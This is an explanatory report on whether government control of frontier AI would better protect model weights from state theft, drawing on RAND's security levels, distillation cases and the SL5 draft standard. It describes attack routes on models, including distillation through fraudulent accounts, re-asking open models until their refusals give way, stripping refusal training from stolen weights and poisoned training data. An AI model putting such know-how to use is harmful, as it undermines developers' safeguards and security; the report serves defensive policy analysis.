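# Government control of frontier AI and the security of model weights

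## Model weights, state attackers and the forms of government control

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems at a given time. Private companies, led by American firms, train them on very large numbers of specialised chips and store each finished model as a file. Anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model. Because these models can help with cyber operations, weapons research and intelligence work, foreign governments have a reason to steal them. Some writers have concluded that companies cannot guard the files alone, and that governments should control or even own the projects that produce the models.

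Whether that conclusion follows is a question about information security. People also argue for and against nationalising AI on other grounds, such as who should profit from it or how much power a state should hold. Those arguments matter here only where they affect the chance of theft or the cost of preventing it.

### Weights, insights and distillation

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A language model converts text into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and the weights determine how much each number counts at each step. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's output. The final weights encode nearly everything the model can do, and in a frontier model they take up terabytes of storage.

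*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why a copy of a model's weights is worth nearly as much as the original. Almost all the money is spent on chips, data and research before the weights exist. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the money spent on training GPT-4 would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and chips to run it on, and an expert might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

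A stolen copy runs without the company's usage rules or monitoring. The company still has its original, so nothing looks missing, and nobody can retrieve the copy. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly by 2024. The thief still lacks the company's engineers, its chips and the better model the company will train next.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that go into building a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that extends the earlier one, includes techniques for training a model, improving it afterwards and running it more efficiently or with better results. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its further training. A rival that obtained this technique before it was published would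 not have gained a model to run, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on. Together, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold reduction each year.

Insights are harder to secure than weights because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable are short enough to pass on in a phone call. But a stolen method is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas stolen weights can be used immediately.

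Distillation means asking a model a great many questions and training another model on the answers, which requires no break-in. Companies do this with their own models to get cheaper versions, and an outsider can attempt it through an ordinary customer account. The new model has some of the original's ability, mostly in the areas the questions covered, but not its weights. RAND lists distillation among the ways to attack a model, and caps on queries per account among the defences.

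Guards and sealed rooms can keep model weights inside a building. They offer less protection against a researcher sharing a method from memory, and none against distillation while the company sells access to the model.

### Grading attackers and defences

RAND's 2024 study also introduced two scales that later work has adopted. Operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, grades attacks by the people, time and money behind them. Security level, from SL1 to SL5, grades defences, and RAND designed each level to stop attacks at the OC level with the same number. Each security level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

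| Level | Resources behind the attack (OC) | Example of an attacker | Example of a defence added at this level (SL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some security skill, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | Staff log in with a second proof of identity besides a password |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone | Weights stay on servers and never go onto laptops |
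| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | A disgruntled employee | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| 4 | A hundred specialists in several fields, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure | A foreign intelligence agency on a standard operation | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the storage system |
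| 5 | A thousand specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | A leading state on one of its few top-priority operations | Stored weights sit behind an air gap, on a network with no outside connection |

The defence in the fourth row works because the file is large. At one megabyte a second, sending a one-terabyte file out of the building takes more than eleven days, which gives a security team time to notice.

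RAND put insiders, people with authorised access who steal or leak, in OC3 with criminal gangs. Insiders have far less money, but a defender must invest about as much to stop either group. The budgets in the top two rows probably overstate the cost of state attacks, because a state that has already built its hacking tools and recruited its agents pays much less for one more operation than it spent on that preparation.

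The OC scale grades operations rather than countries. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A company assessing the threat therefore has to consider how badly a foreign state wants its model, as well as how skilled that state's hackers are. There is little doubt that such states are skilled. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* lists Microsoft, the US State Department and American telephone companies among the recent victims of Chinese operations.

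RAND words its claims more cautiously at higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority attempts. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. A first version of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, has since appeared. RAND based the scales on interviews with about thirty experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels, on which the case for government control depends. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

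Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same five grades of attacker to algorithmic insights, but with a separate set of security levels. A company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights.

### From advice to ownership

Nationalisation usually means that the state takes ownership of a company or its assets. In *Soft Nationalization*, an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Cheng and Katzke (2024) predicted that the US government would do this to AI companies only as a last resort. They used "soft nationalization" to mean a gradual growth of state control through separate policy measures that can leave private owners in place. They described thirteen sets of these measures without recommending any, and expected officials to use as many as national security seemed to require.

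They gave several reasons for thinking a full takeover unlikely. It would remove the competition that many policymakers credit for the American lead, and meet fierce legal and political resistance, since some of the parent companies are worth more than a trillion dollars each. Lighter measures would also probably give the government what it wanted. When one reader objected that a government frightened enough of AI would find a way round the legal and economic obstacles, they answered that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that a state interested mainly in military and security uses might see little extra value in ownership.

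Their account is a forecast of what the government will do, and it covers much more than theft. Only four of the thirteen sets, those on personnel, research secrecy, cybersecurity and containment, aim directly at containing people, information or models. Others deal with taxes, customers, board seats or the supply of chips. A government could therefore carry out much of soft nationalization without making the weights any safer.

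Seven forms of government involvement matter most for the weights. The weakest is advice and threat intelligence, in which an agency warns a company that a foreign service has targeted it, or lends experts to test its defences. The government gains no power over the weights, and the company may ignore the warning. Even this form depends on legislation. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* that the liability protection for American businesses that share cyberattack data with federal agencies relied on a stopgap measure due to expire in December 2026.

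Mandatory security standards require companies to follow what was previously only advice. A government can prescribe where the weights are stored, who may access them and how soon the company must report a break-in, and it can send auditors to check. The company keeps possession of the weights. Cheng and Katzke cite as precedents a cybersecurity clause in American defence contracts and the physical protection rules for nuclear plants.

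Control over release concerns who may use a finished model. A government with this power can delay a launch, limit access to approved customers or forbid a company to publish the weights. The United States came close to exercising this power in 2026, when it temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the episode as a first test of who has the authority to decide. A ban on publishing the weights keeps a foreign state from simply downloading them, but it doesn't make the server that stores them more secure.

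In defence contracting, the government is a customer and writes security requirements into the contract, which a company can decline but must follow once it signs. The government can require that a particular model be handled only by people with a security clearance (official permission to see classified information), in guarded rooms and on separate networks. It can also obtain its own copy of the weights. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a state that holds the weights can use the model on its own terms, whatever the vendor's policy. A foreign state would want the weights for the same reason. Each extra copy must be guarded as well as the first, since attackers can get around a good defence through a less secure copy, according to RAND.

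The Defense Production Act, an American law of 1950, lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work when national defence calls for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). It does not let the president seize a company. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

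It is uncertain how much the Act could do about model weights. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters, and it came up again in a dispute in February 2026 (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*). In principle, a compulsory contract could include security terms. But experts warned that nobody had tested such powers on frontier models (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). Phillips also noted in September that the Act was due to expire in December.

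A single state-directed project would put all of a country's frontier training inside one organisation. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) analysed such a project without taking a position on its merits. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. Hastings-Woodhouse suggested that the Defense Production Act might be enough to create one. The government would claim the computing power that frontier training requires, which would effectively ban private training runs without the government having to buy any companies. Whether the law permits this is disputed. A government running such a project would decide where the country's only frontier weights were kept, who worked on them and whether anyone outside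 the project could use them.

Ownership comes in degrees. A government can buy a minority stake, or hold a "golden share" that carries a veto over major decisions. It can take a majority, as the United States did with General Motors in 2009, or buy the whole company. A sole owner can move the weights to a military site, hand them to an agency or delete them, but a minority shareholder can do none of this alone. A minority shareholder also has less power over the weights than a regulator with a binding security standard, so the order of the forms of control from weakest to strongest is only approximate.

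### Help, control, ownership and centralisation

People arguing about nationalising AI often conflate four things that can occur separately. Help is government support that a company can refuse, such as a warning, an expert on loan or the use of a secure building. Control is the power to decide how a company builds, stores, uses or releases a model, whether or not the company agrees. Ownership is legal title. Centralisation depends on how many organisations in a country or alliance train frontier models.

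A government can control a secret technology without owning the company that develops it or centralising the work. Skunk Works, which designs classified aircraft, is a division of Lockheed Martin and belongs to that company's shareholders. Yet the government decides which engineers may see a classified design, where they may work on it and who may buy the result, and an engineer who talks about it can go to prison. Rival contractors can work under the same rules.

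Those who want government control of AI can correctly point out that the state sets the security terms in this example, and those who oppose nationalisation that a private firm carries them out. The example undermines the narrower claim that a state must own whatever it wants to protect.

Other combinations exist. The Cairo Review describes Chinese practice as "state steering", in which the state directs formally private AI companies through party channels, data rules and the allocation of computing power. The US government partly owns the chipmaker Intel, but a shareholding does not by itself change who can log in to a server. A merger of two private AI companies would bring some centralisation without government involvement. The Cairo Review essay proposes that the real issues are custody, access, authority over release and the right to the final decision. Custody and access matter most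 for theft, because a thief has to get past whoever holds the weights file and whoever may open it.

### The argument in five premises

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicts a government-led "Project" to build superintelligent AI, is a prominent version of the case for state control. Reduced to its security core, that case has five premises:

1. A foreign state would gain greatly by stealing a frontier model.
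2. Companies alone cannot stop a top-priority attempt.
3. A government can supply what is missing.
4. It must take control to do so.
5. Control does not raise the threat, or cause other harm, enough to cancel the gain.

The conclusion depends on every premise. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all were true would be about 33 per cent. But they are not independent. The more a state would gain from a model, the more likely it is to make the theft one of its few OC5 operations, so evidence for premise 1 also supports premise 2. The same evidence makes premise 3 harder to defend, because the government would then have to keep out the world's best attackers, and RAND names several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that spent heavily on security and still suffered severe breaches.

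Premise 4 is easy to assume without noticing. RAND's finding that SL5 will probably require assistance from the national security community supports premise 3, but a company could accept that assistance and still make all its own decisions. "Control" also covers everything from a binding security standard to outright seizure, and showing that a standard is needed does not establish the need for a single project, let alone government ownership.

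Premise 5 can fail even if government control improves security. The Cairo Review warns that Washington and Beijing each see the other's closer ties with AI companies as a sign of militarisation, and a model that looks like a weapon is a more attractive target. If government control raised a company from SL3 to SL4 but also led a foreign state to upgrade the theft of its weights from a standard operation to a top-priority one, the company would still be one level short of the security it needed.

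## What a foreign state would gain by stealing a frontier model

The case for government control assumes that a foreign state would gain greatly by stealing a frontier model. The state could use the model without the developer's safeguards, for instance to break into another country's networks. Its AI industry could make up the months by which the stolen model leads its own models. And if the model is good enough at AI research, the state's developers could use it to speed up all their later work.

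The size of these gains depends on what the state already has. A model slightly better than one it can download for free is worth little for ordinary use, but even a small improvement may matter if the better model can do research that the free one can't.

### What a state can download for free

Any state with enough chips can run the best open-weight model, so the gain from stealing a closed model is what it can do beyond that open one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Kimi scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached first, while the leading closed model scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot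 published the weights in November, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open model. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

Open models are further behind in cybersecurity, the field of most interest to an intelligence service. Barry estimated the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier.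 On a 32-step network attack, it got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results are better evidence of the gap between open and closed models than of what either could do to a well-guarded target.

Estimates of China's lag in cyber capabilities can go out of date quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous of these capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled leading American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But three months after that release, Epoch AI still found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, so catching up on general tests had not closed the cyber gap.

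### Use without safeguards

Stealing a model lets a state avoid the developer's usage rules and monitoring, but so does downloading an open model. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models. One model occasionally refused a task, which testers overcame by asking again. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or potentially dangerous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

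Open models can already do serious damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

Theft therefore adds only the newest closed models' lead over open ones, which can still be large. AISI recorded some of its biggest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Rosen and Covino recount in *After Mythos* that Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous to release publicly. Defenders with access to such a model can use the months before open models catch up to find and repair weaknesses. A state that stole the model could attack during those months, possibly before anyone knew of the theft.

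### Distillation as a cheaper way to catch up

A state's developers can also narrow the gap by training their own models on an American model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of doing this with Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during that time, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

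In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused the same three companies of distillation, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote in a joint advisory (2026) that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knows about it. OpenAI also accused Moonshot that month, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

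Some of these claims are better supported than others. Anthropic published its counts and described how it traced the accounts, partly through request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). When American officials accused Moonshot of distilling a rival to make Kimi K3, researchers objected that evidence was lacking, and some credited the company's technical innovations instead (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The accusers are American companies and agencies with an interest in the dispute. There is still good evidence that large-scale distillation has taken place, but it is much less clear how much of any Chinese model's ability comes from it.

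Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) roughly estimates that distillation might let a company reach similar abilities with several times less computing power, though its author calls the estimate weakly supported. Distillation takes little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model into smaller ones, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But the results get worse as the receiving model shrinks. On a competition mathematics test, R1 scored 80 per cent, a mid-sized model trained on its answers scored 73 per cent and the smallest scored 29 per cent. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere, so the three-month general gap may understate how far behind they are.

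A foreign state gains less by stealing a model if the developer sells access to it, because the state can already get part of what it wants through distillation. It cannot distill a model that the developer keeps to itself.

### Chips and engineers

A state that steals a model needs chips to run it, and China is short of them. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it couldn't meet demand. Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that even if the Chinese chipmaker Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own 2028 supply of the necessary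 memory, it would produce about 11 per cent as much as its American rival Nvidia.

American export policy could make a stolen model more valuable to China faster, by giving it more computing power. If the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would get more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit* from the Council on Foreign Relations.

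A shortage of chips limits some uses of a stolen model more than others. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one data centre in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model needs at least 25 of them. By that crude measure, the centre could hold about 3,000 copies, probably more than enough for a hacking unit. Automating AI research is harder, because the copies would need the same chips as the experiments they design. Epoch AI found that experiments already take most of the computing budget at AI companies.

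The thief also needs engineers to get the model working on unfamiliar chips, connect it to other software and adapt it to new tasks. Removing its safeguards may be easier, since anyone with the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse requests. China has the engineers because it has companies that build models close to the frontier. A state with good hackers but no AI industry would find a stolen model much harder to exploit.

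### Unreleased models and automated research

Raschka, Barry and AISI measure the gap between open models and closed models that are on sale or otherwise available for testing. Rosen and Covino note that AI companies usually run their most advanced models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. They do not say how far ahead these unreleased models are, and companies have reasons not to reveal it. They estimate that China is seven to eight months behind the American frontier, which is longer than the general gap for open models.

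The case for a large gain rests on such an internal model. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner conceded that stealing GPT-4 would not help China much, but he worried about the theft of a model that could do the work of AI researchers. Even a rival that was far behind could run many copies of it to design a better model, use that one to design the next, and erase the American lead. He argued that the United States would then have to race and would lose the time it needed to make the technology safe.

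This would happen only if the stolen model sped up research substantially and the thief had enough chips to use it for research. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the speed-up inside frontier companies was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. It also pointed out that companies with the most chips can run the most copies. A thief with a tenth of the victim's computing power would therefore probably get a smaller boost from the same model.

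### Illustration: how many months a theft is worth

Suppose a rival is three months behind the public frontier, the same gap Raschka gives for open models, and steals an internal model that is assumed to be four months ahead of that frontier. The stolen model is then seven months ahead of the rival's best. If the rival needs a month to get it running, it has the model six months sooner than it could have built an equal one.

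This gain is temporary, because a finished model doesn't show the rival how to build the next one. If the rival's research continues at its old pace, the rival will produce an equally good model seven months after the theft, and the stolen copy will no longer give it any advantage.

Suppose the stolen model, once running, doubles the rival's research speed for six months. The rival makes twelve months of progress in that time instead of six, and it keeps the extra six months even if its research then slows to the old pace. The table compares the two sides' own best work seven months after the theft. The units are months of progress at the normal pace, counted from the public frontier on the day of the theft.

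| What happens | Rival | Victim | Rival's gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| Theft, but nobody's research speeds up | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| Theft doubles the rival's research speed | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| No theft, and the model doubles the victim's research speed | 4 | 17 | 13 |
| Theft, and the model doubles both sides' research speed | 10 | 17 | 7 |

If the stolen model speeds up only the rival's progress, the rival nearly catches the victim. But the victim is likely to speed up too, since it has the same model and probably more chips. If both speed up equally, the rival ends up seven months behind, as it began, instead of the 13 months it would have been without the theft. In both cases, the theft gains the rival six months of progress.

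The result depends on the assumed speed-up. A 20 per cent increase over the same six months would add only 1.2 months, while tripling the speed would add twelve. The illustration also leaves out the feedback that Aschenbrenner feared. If each improved model speeds up research further, six months is too low an estimate.

### Why methods are harder to protect than a file

A rival could also save research time by stealing the methods behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some algorithmic insights more valuable than any single model, because a developer can apply them to every model it builds afterwards. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* estimates that the methods American companies would develop over the following years would be worth as much as having ten to a hundred times more computing power. He concluded that methods needed strong protection years before weights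 did, since companies were already developing the techniques that later models would use.

For their July 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty experts and identified 44 techniques that could help someone obtain an insight without permission. They grouped these into nine categories, including bribery, software flaws, physical break-ins and tampering with suppliers. Most of the techniques also threaten weights. The study added six techniques for insights, including drawing a researcher out in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and getting information from former employees. The experts worried most about attacks on people. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords or badly configured systems.

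Methods are less bulky than a weights file, and a company can't lock them up in a single place. The study found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. A company's own AI tools can also put methods at risk, since a coding assistant with access to all the company's code may reveal a method to an employee who isn't supposed to know it.

The study's five insight security levels therefore depend on limiting how much any one person knows, and each builds on the protection of the weights themselves. The first is mostly ordinary good practice. At the second, staff share sensitive research only with teams that need it. The third makes those divisions formal and adds monitoring for insider threats. The fourth separates the systems of different groups cryptographically, restricts foreign travel, and requires staff to report certain relationships. At the fifth,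 researchers work on protected insights only at approved sites, where they might also live, and nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups. This last rule is a severe restriction in a field where progress often comes from combining ideas. The experts disagreed about whether such measures were worthwhile.

Stolen methods may also be worth less than Aschenbrenner thought. Some lose their value within weeks because rivals discover them independently. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, several companies produced their own within months, according to Epoch AI. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. In such cases a thief saves only the time until somebody works the method out. Epoch AI also doubted that copied methods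 could make up for having a tenth of the computing power, especially since the leading companies can copy their rivals too.

Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their methods secret, but the measured gap is a matter of months. Leaked secrets, distillation and independent discovery could each explain the small gap, and benchmark scores don't show which explanation is right.

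### What to protect first

A government should give priority to protecting the weights of the strongest unreleased models, above all any that can substantially speed up AI research. A rival can't download these models or distil them through a customer account, and stealing one could let it make research progress that remains useful after the model is out of date. Models with cyber abilities well beyond those of open models deserve the same priority, and Mythos Preview showed that such models already exist. The case that a foreign state would gain greatly from theft is strong for both kinds of model, but weak for a general-purpose model already on sale, which might put the rival ahead by only about three months compared with where it would otherwise be.

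Security for the weights has to be in place before training produces a model that can automate research, because the weights are most valuable while few people outside the company know they exist. *Situational Awareness* estimates that building the necessary infrastructure takes years, so a government that waits for proof of this ability will probably be too late. The weights need less protection once rivals have equally good models of their own.

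Methods need protection earlier than weights do, but more selectively. The methods most worth protecting are those that rivals are unlikely to find soon and that would help build a model capable of automating research. Companies can already take the easier steps without government control, such as restricting sensitive research to the teams that need it.

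## What protection against a top-priority state attack requires

A foreign state might well use one of its few OC5 operations to target an unreleased model that could speed up AI research. Premise 2 is that companies alone can't stop such an attempt, and premise 3 is that a government can supply what they lack. Both depend on what the defence consists of and which parts a company could put in place with enough money and effort.

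### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked for frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security posts, and six were government information security specialists. The rest were security experts from industry, independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats. RAND used these interviews and published cases to compile a list of 38 ways to steal weights, which it calls attack vectors. Almost all have precedents in real attacks on other systems.

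The attack vectors fall into nine categories. Four belong to ordinary computer security, namely running unauthorised code, misusing someone's login, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing it. The other five are covert access to networks (for example by wiretap), physical intrusion, tampering with suppliers, recruiting or coercing people, and attacks specific to AI. The list runs from a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer to a military takeover of the building. Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, because an attacker needs only one way in.

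RAND then asked experts how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each vector against an average technology company with SL1 defences. For eight vectors, the experts gave every attacker below OC4 the lowest score, a chance of at most 20 per cent, but gave states a higher one. One is getting an agent hired. The experts gave a standard state operation a 40 to 60 per cent chance of succeeding at this, and a top-priority operation more than 80 per cent. Another is planting a weakness in a security product. A company that prepares only for criminals may overlook all eight.

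These scores are rough averages of opinion, and RAND warned that they might be too low, since most advanced state attacks never become public.

Because a leading state will have methods the defender has never heard of, RAND's higher security levels require several independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if it would still hold after all the others had failed. If an attacker had an even chance of beating each layer, one attempt in four would get through two layers, and one in 256 would get through eight. But this assumes that the layers fail separately, and a bribed administrator might open several at once.

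RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls sharply, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a large cut unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. RAND's figures for SL3 are higher: up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a connection that limits output, up to 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. RAND added that the choice between security and access is less stark if most researchers use the weights through software that prevents them from reading the file.

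Experts were similarly divided over limiting how fast data can leave. Some considered this an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. In general, the experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity the most.

RAND found that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, partly because the necessary equipment was not available. It judged that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. For models in everyday use, it proposed sealed hardware that would hold the weights and answer queries but be physically unable to release the weights. RAND knew of no working example of such hardware.

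### A network with no outside connection

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from March 2026, turns RAND's top security level into requirements for buildings, equipment and staff. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group, wrote it with help from AI companies' security staff, government specialists and data-centre operators. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. The task force wants AI companies to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The task force has in mind a company that is close to automating AI research and might gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

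The draft confines all work on protected models to an air-gapped network, which customers can't reach. The network may span several sites connected by encrypted lines. Each line needs two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

A company can disconnect its network without anyone's permission, but it would need state help to get the best equipment for connecting its sites. Only the government and its contractors can use the highest grade of encryption device, which the NSA certifies. The task force lists as an open question whether encryption can protect a long-distance line from a leading state, no matter how many of these devices the company puts in series.

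The network still has to take in data, and an attacker can hide material that corrupts a model in training data or code. The draft requires the company to hold everything from outside in a separate area until software has screened it, with people reviewing what the software flags. But the task force concedes that the best available screening fails against sophisticated attackers. Reliable screening is an unsolved research problem, and putting the state in charge of the network would not solve it.

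Inside the network, the weights are kept in still more isolated areas called weight enclaves. All work that touches the weights directly, including training and fine-tuning, happens there, and only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed can run. Researchers can't write and try out code inside an enclave the way they are used to. Experiments that the models design run elsewhere on the network, in confined environments with few privileges.

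A company can build enclaves on its own, but its researchers would have to change how they work. RAND noted that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives the user full access to the weights. A company would have to rebuild such tools or do without them.

### How much a slow connection protects

The draft also limits how fast data can leave an enclave, with a hardware cap like the one RAND introduces at SL4. The cap still holds if every other defence fails and nobody notices.

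A two-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits. A thief could copy all of it out in about 4.4 hours at one gigabit per second, a speed many homes can buy, but would need about 185 days at one megabit per second.

A thief can shrink the file before sending it out. RAND notes that models still work reasonably well with only four bits for each weight. If the company stores each weight in 16 bits, a four-bit copy is a quarter of the size. Many models also consist of partly separate sub-networks, and RAND thought that even a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous abilities. The table shows how long it would take to send out each version. Its last column uses RAND's suggested SL4 limit, which allows no more than 5 per cent of the weights' size to leave in a year.

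| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 100 gigabytes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days | 20 years |
| A four-bit copy | 500 gigabytes | 67 minutes | 46 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the four-bit copy | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 12 days | 15 months |

Compression therefore cuts the copying time from half a year to less than two weeks. RAND advises companies to set limits as if the weights were at most a tenth the size of the file. In this example, that would reduce the yearly allowance from 100 gigabytes to 10, and the smallest copy would take twelve and a half years.

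A slow connection can still carry a lot of text. At about four bytes per token, one megabit per second carries some 31,000 tokens per second. That is plenty for a research team, but it would serve only about 600 customers at once if each received 50 tokens a second. A company could reduce the data it sends out by keeping more of the processing inside the enclave, for instance by sending a model's final answers without its reasoning. Limiting the connection speed still depends on the weights being much larger than the output the company needs, so it would protect a small but dangerous model poorly.

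A bandwidth limit does not stop someone from carrying the file out of the building. Two terabytes fit on a drive the size of a matchbox, and walking out with one in ten minutes is equivalent to transferring data at 27 gigabits per second, far faster than the restricted connection.

The draft relies on portable media, so it can't ban them outright. Enclaves at different sites aren't allowed to connect directly, so anything too big for the outbound limit must travel on encrypted drives. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, or require something like a daily exchange of drives. A thief who intercepts a drive also needs the key, but a typical key is only 256 bits long and would pass through a one-megabit connection in less than a thousandth of a second. The key therefore has to stay inside hardware that won't release it.

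RAND's SL5 rules limit the capacity of ordinary portable media leaving the isolated network to a hundredth of the size of the weights, which is 20 gigabytes in this example. A thief would need a hundred discs for the whole file, but only seven for the smallest copy in the table. Several people must approve each transfer, and guards and searches have to stop unapproved media from leaving. A company can put these measures in place without the state's help.

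### Shielded rooms and safer chips

An eavesdropper can sometimes reconstruct the data inside electronic equipment from its faint radio signals, its sounds and changes in its power use. The draft therefore adapts American intelligence agencies' construction rules for rooms that hold secret material. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, usually with no windows. The rules forbid wireless devices, and people enter one at a time through double-doored chambers. Servers that hold weights also go in shielded cabinets, which weaken escaping signals by a factor of ten billion.

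*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study by the American company Gladstone AI, describes a demonstration in which hackers worked out the structure of a small AI model from the power consumption of the hardware running it. Stealing the weights this way would be much harder, because such signals usually carry little data. Harris and Harris think some states may be able to do it under certain conditions, but they redacted most of their evidence, so outsiders can't judge the claim.

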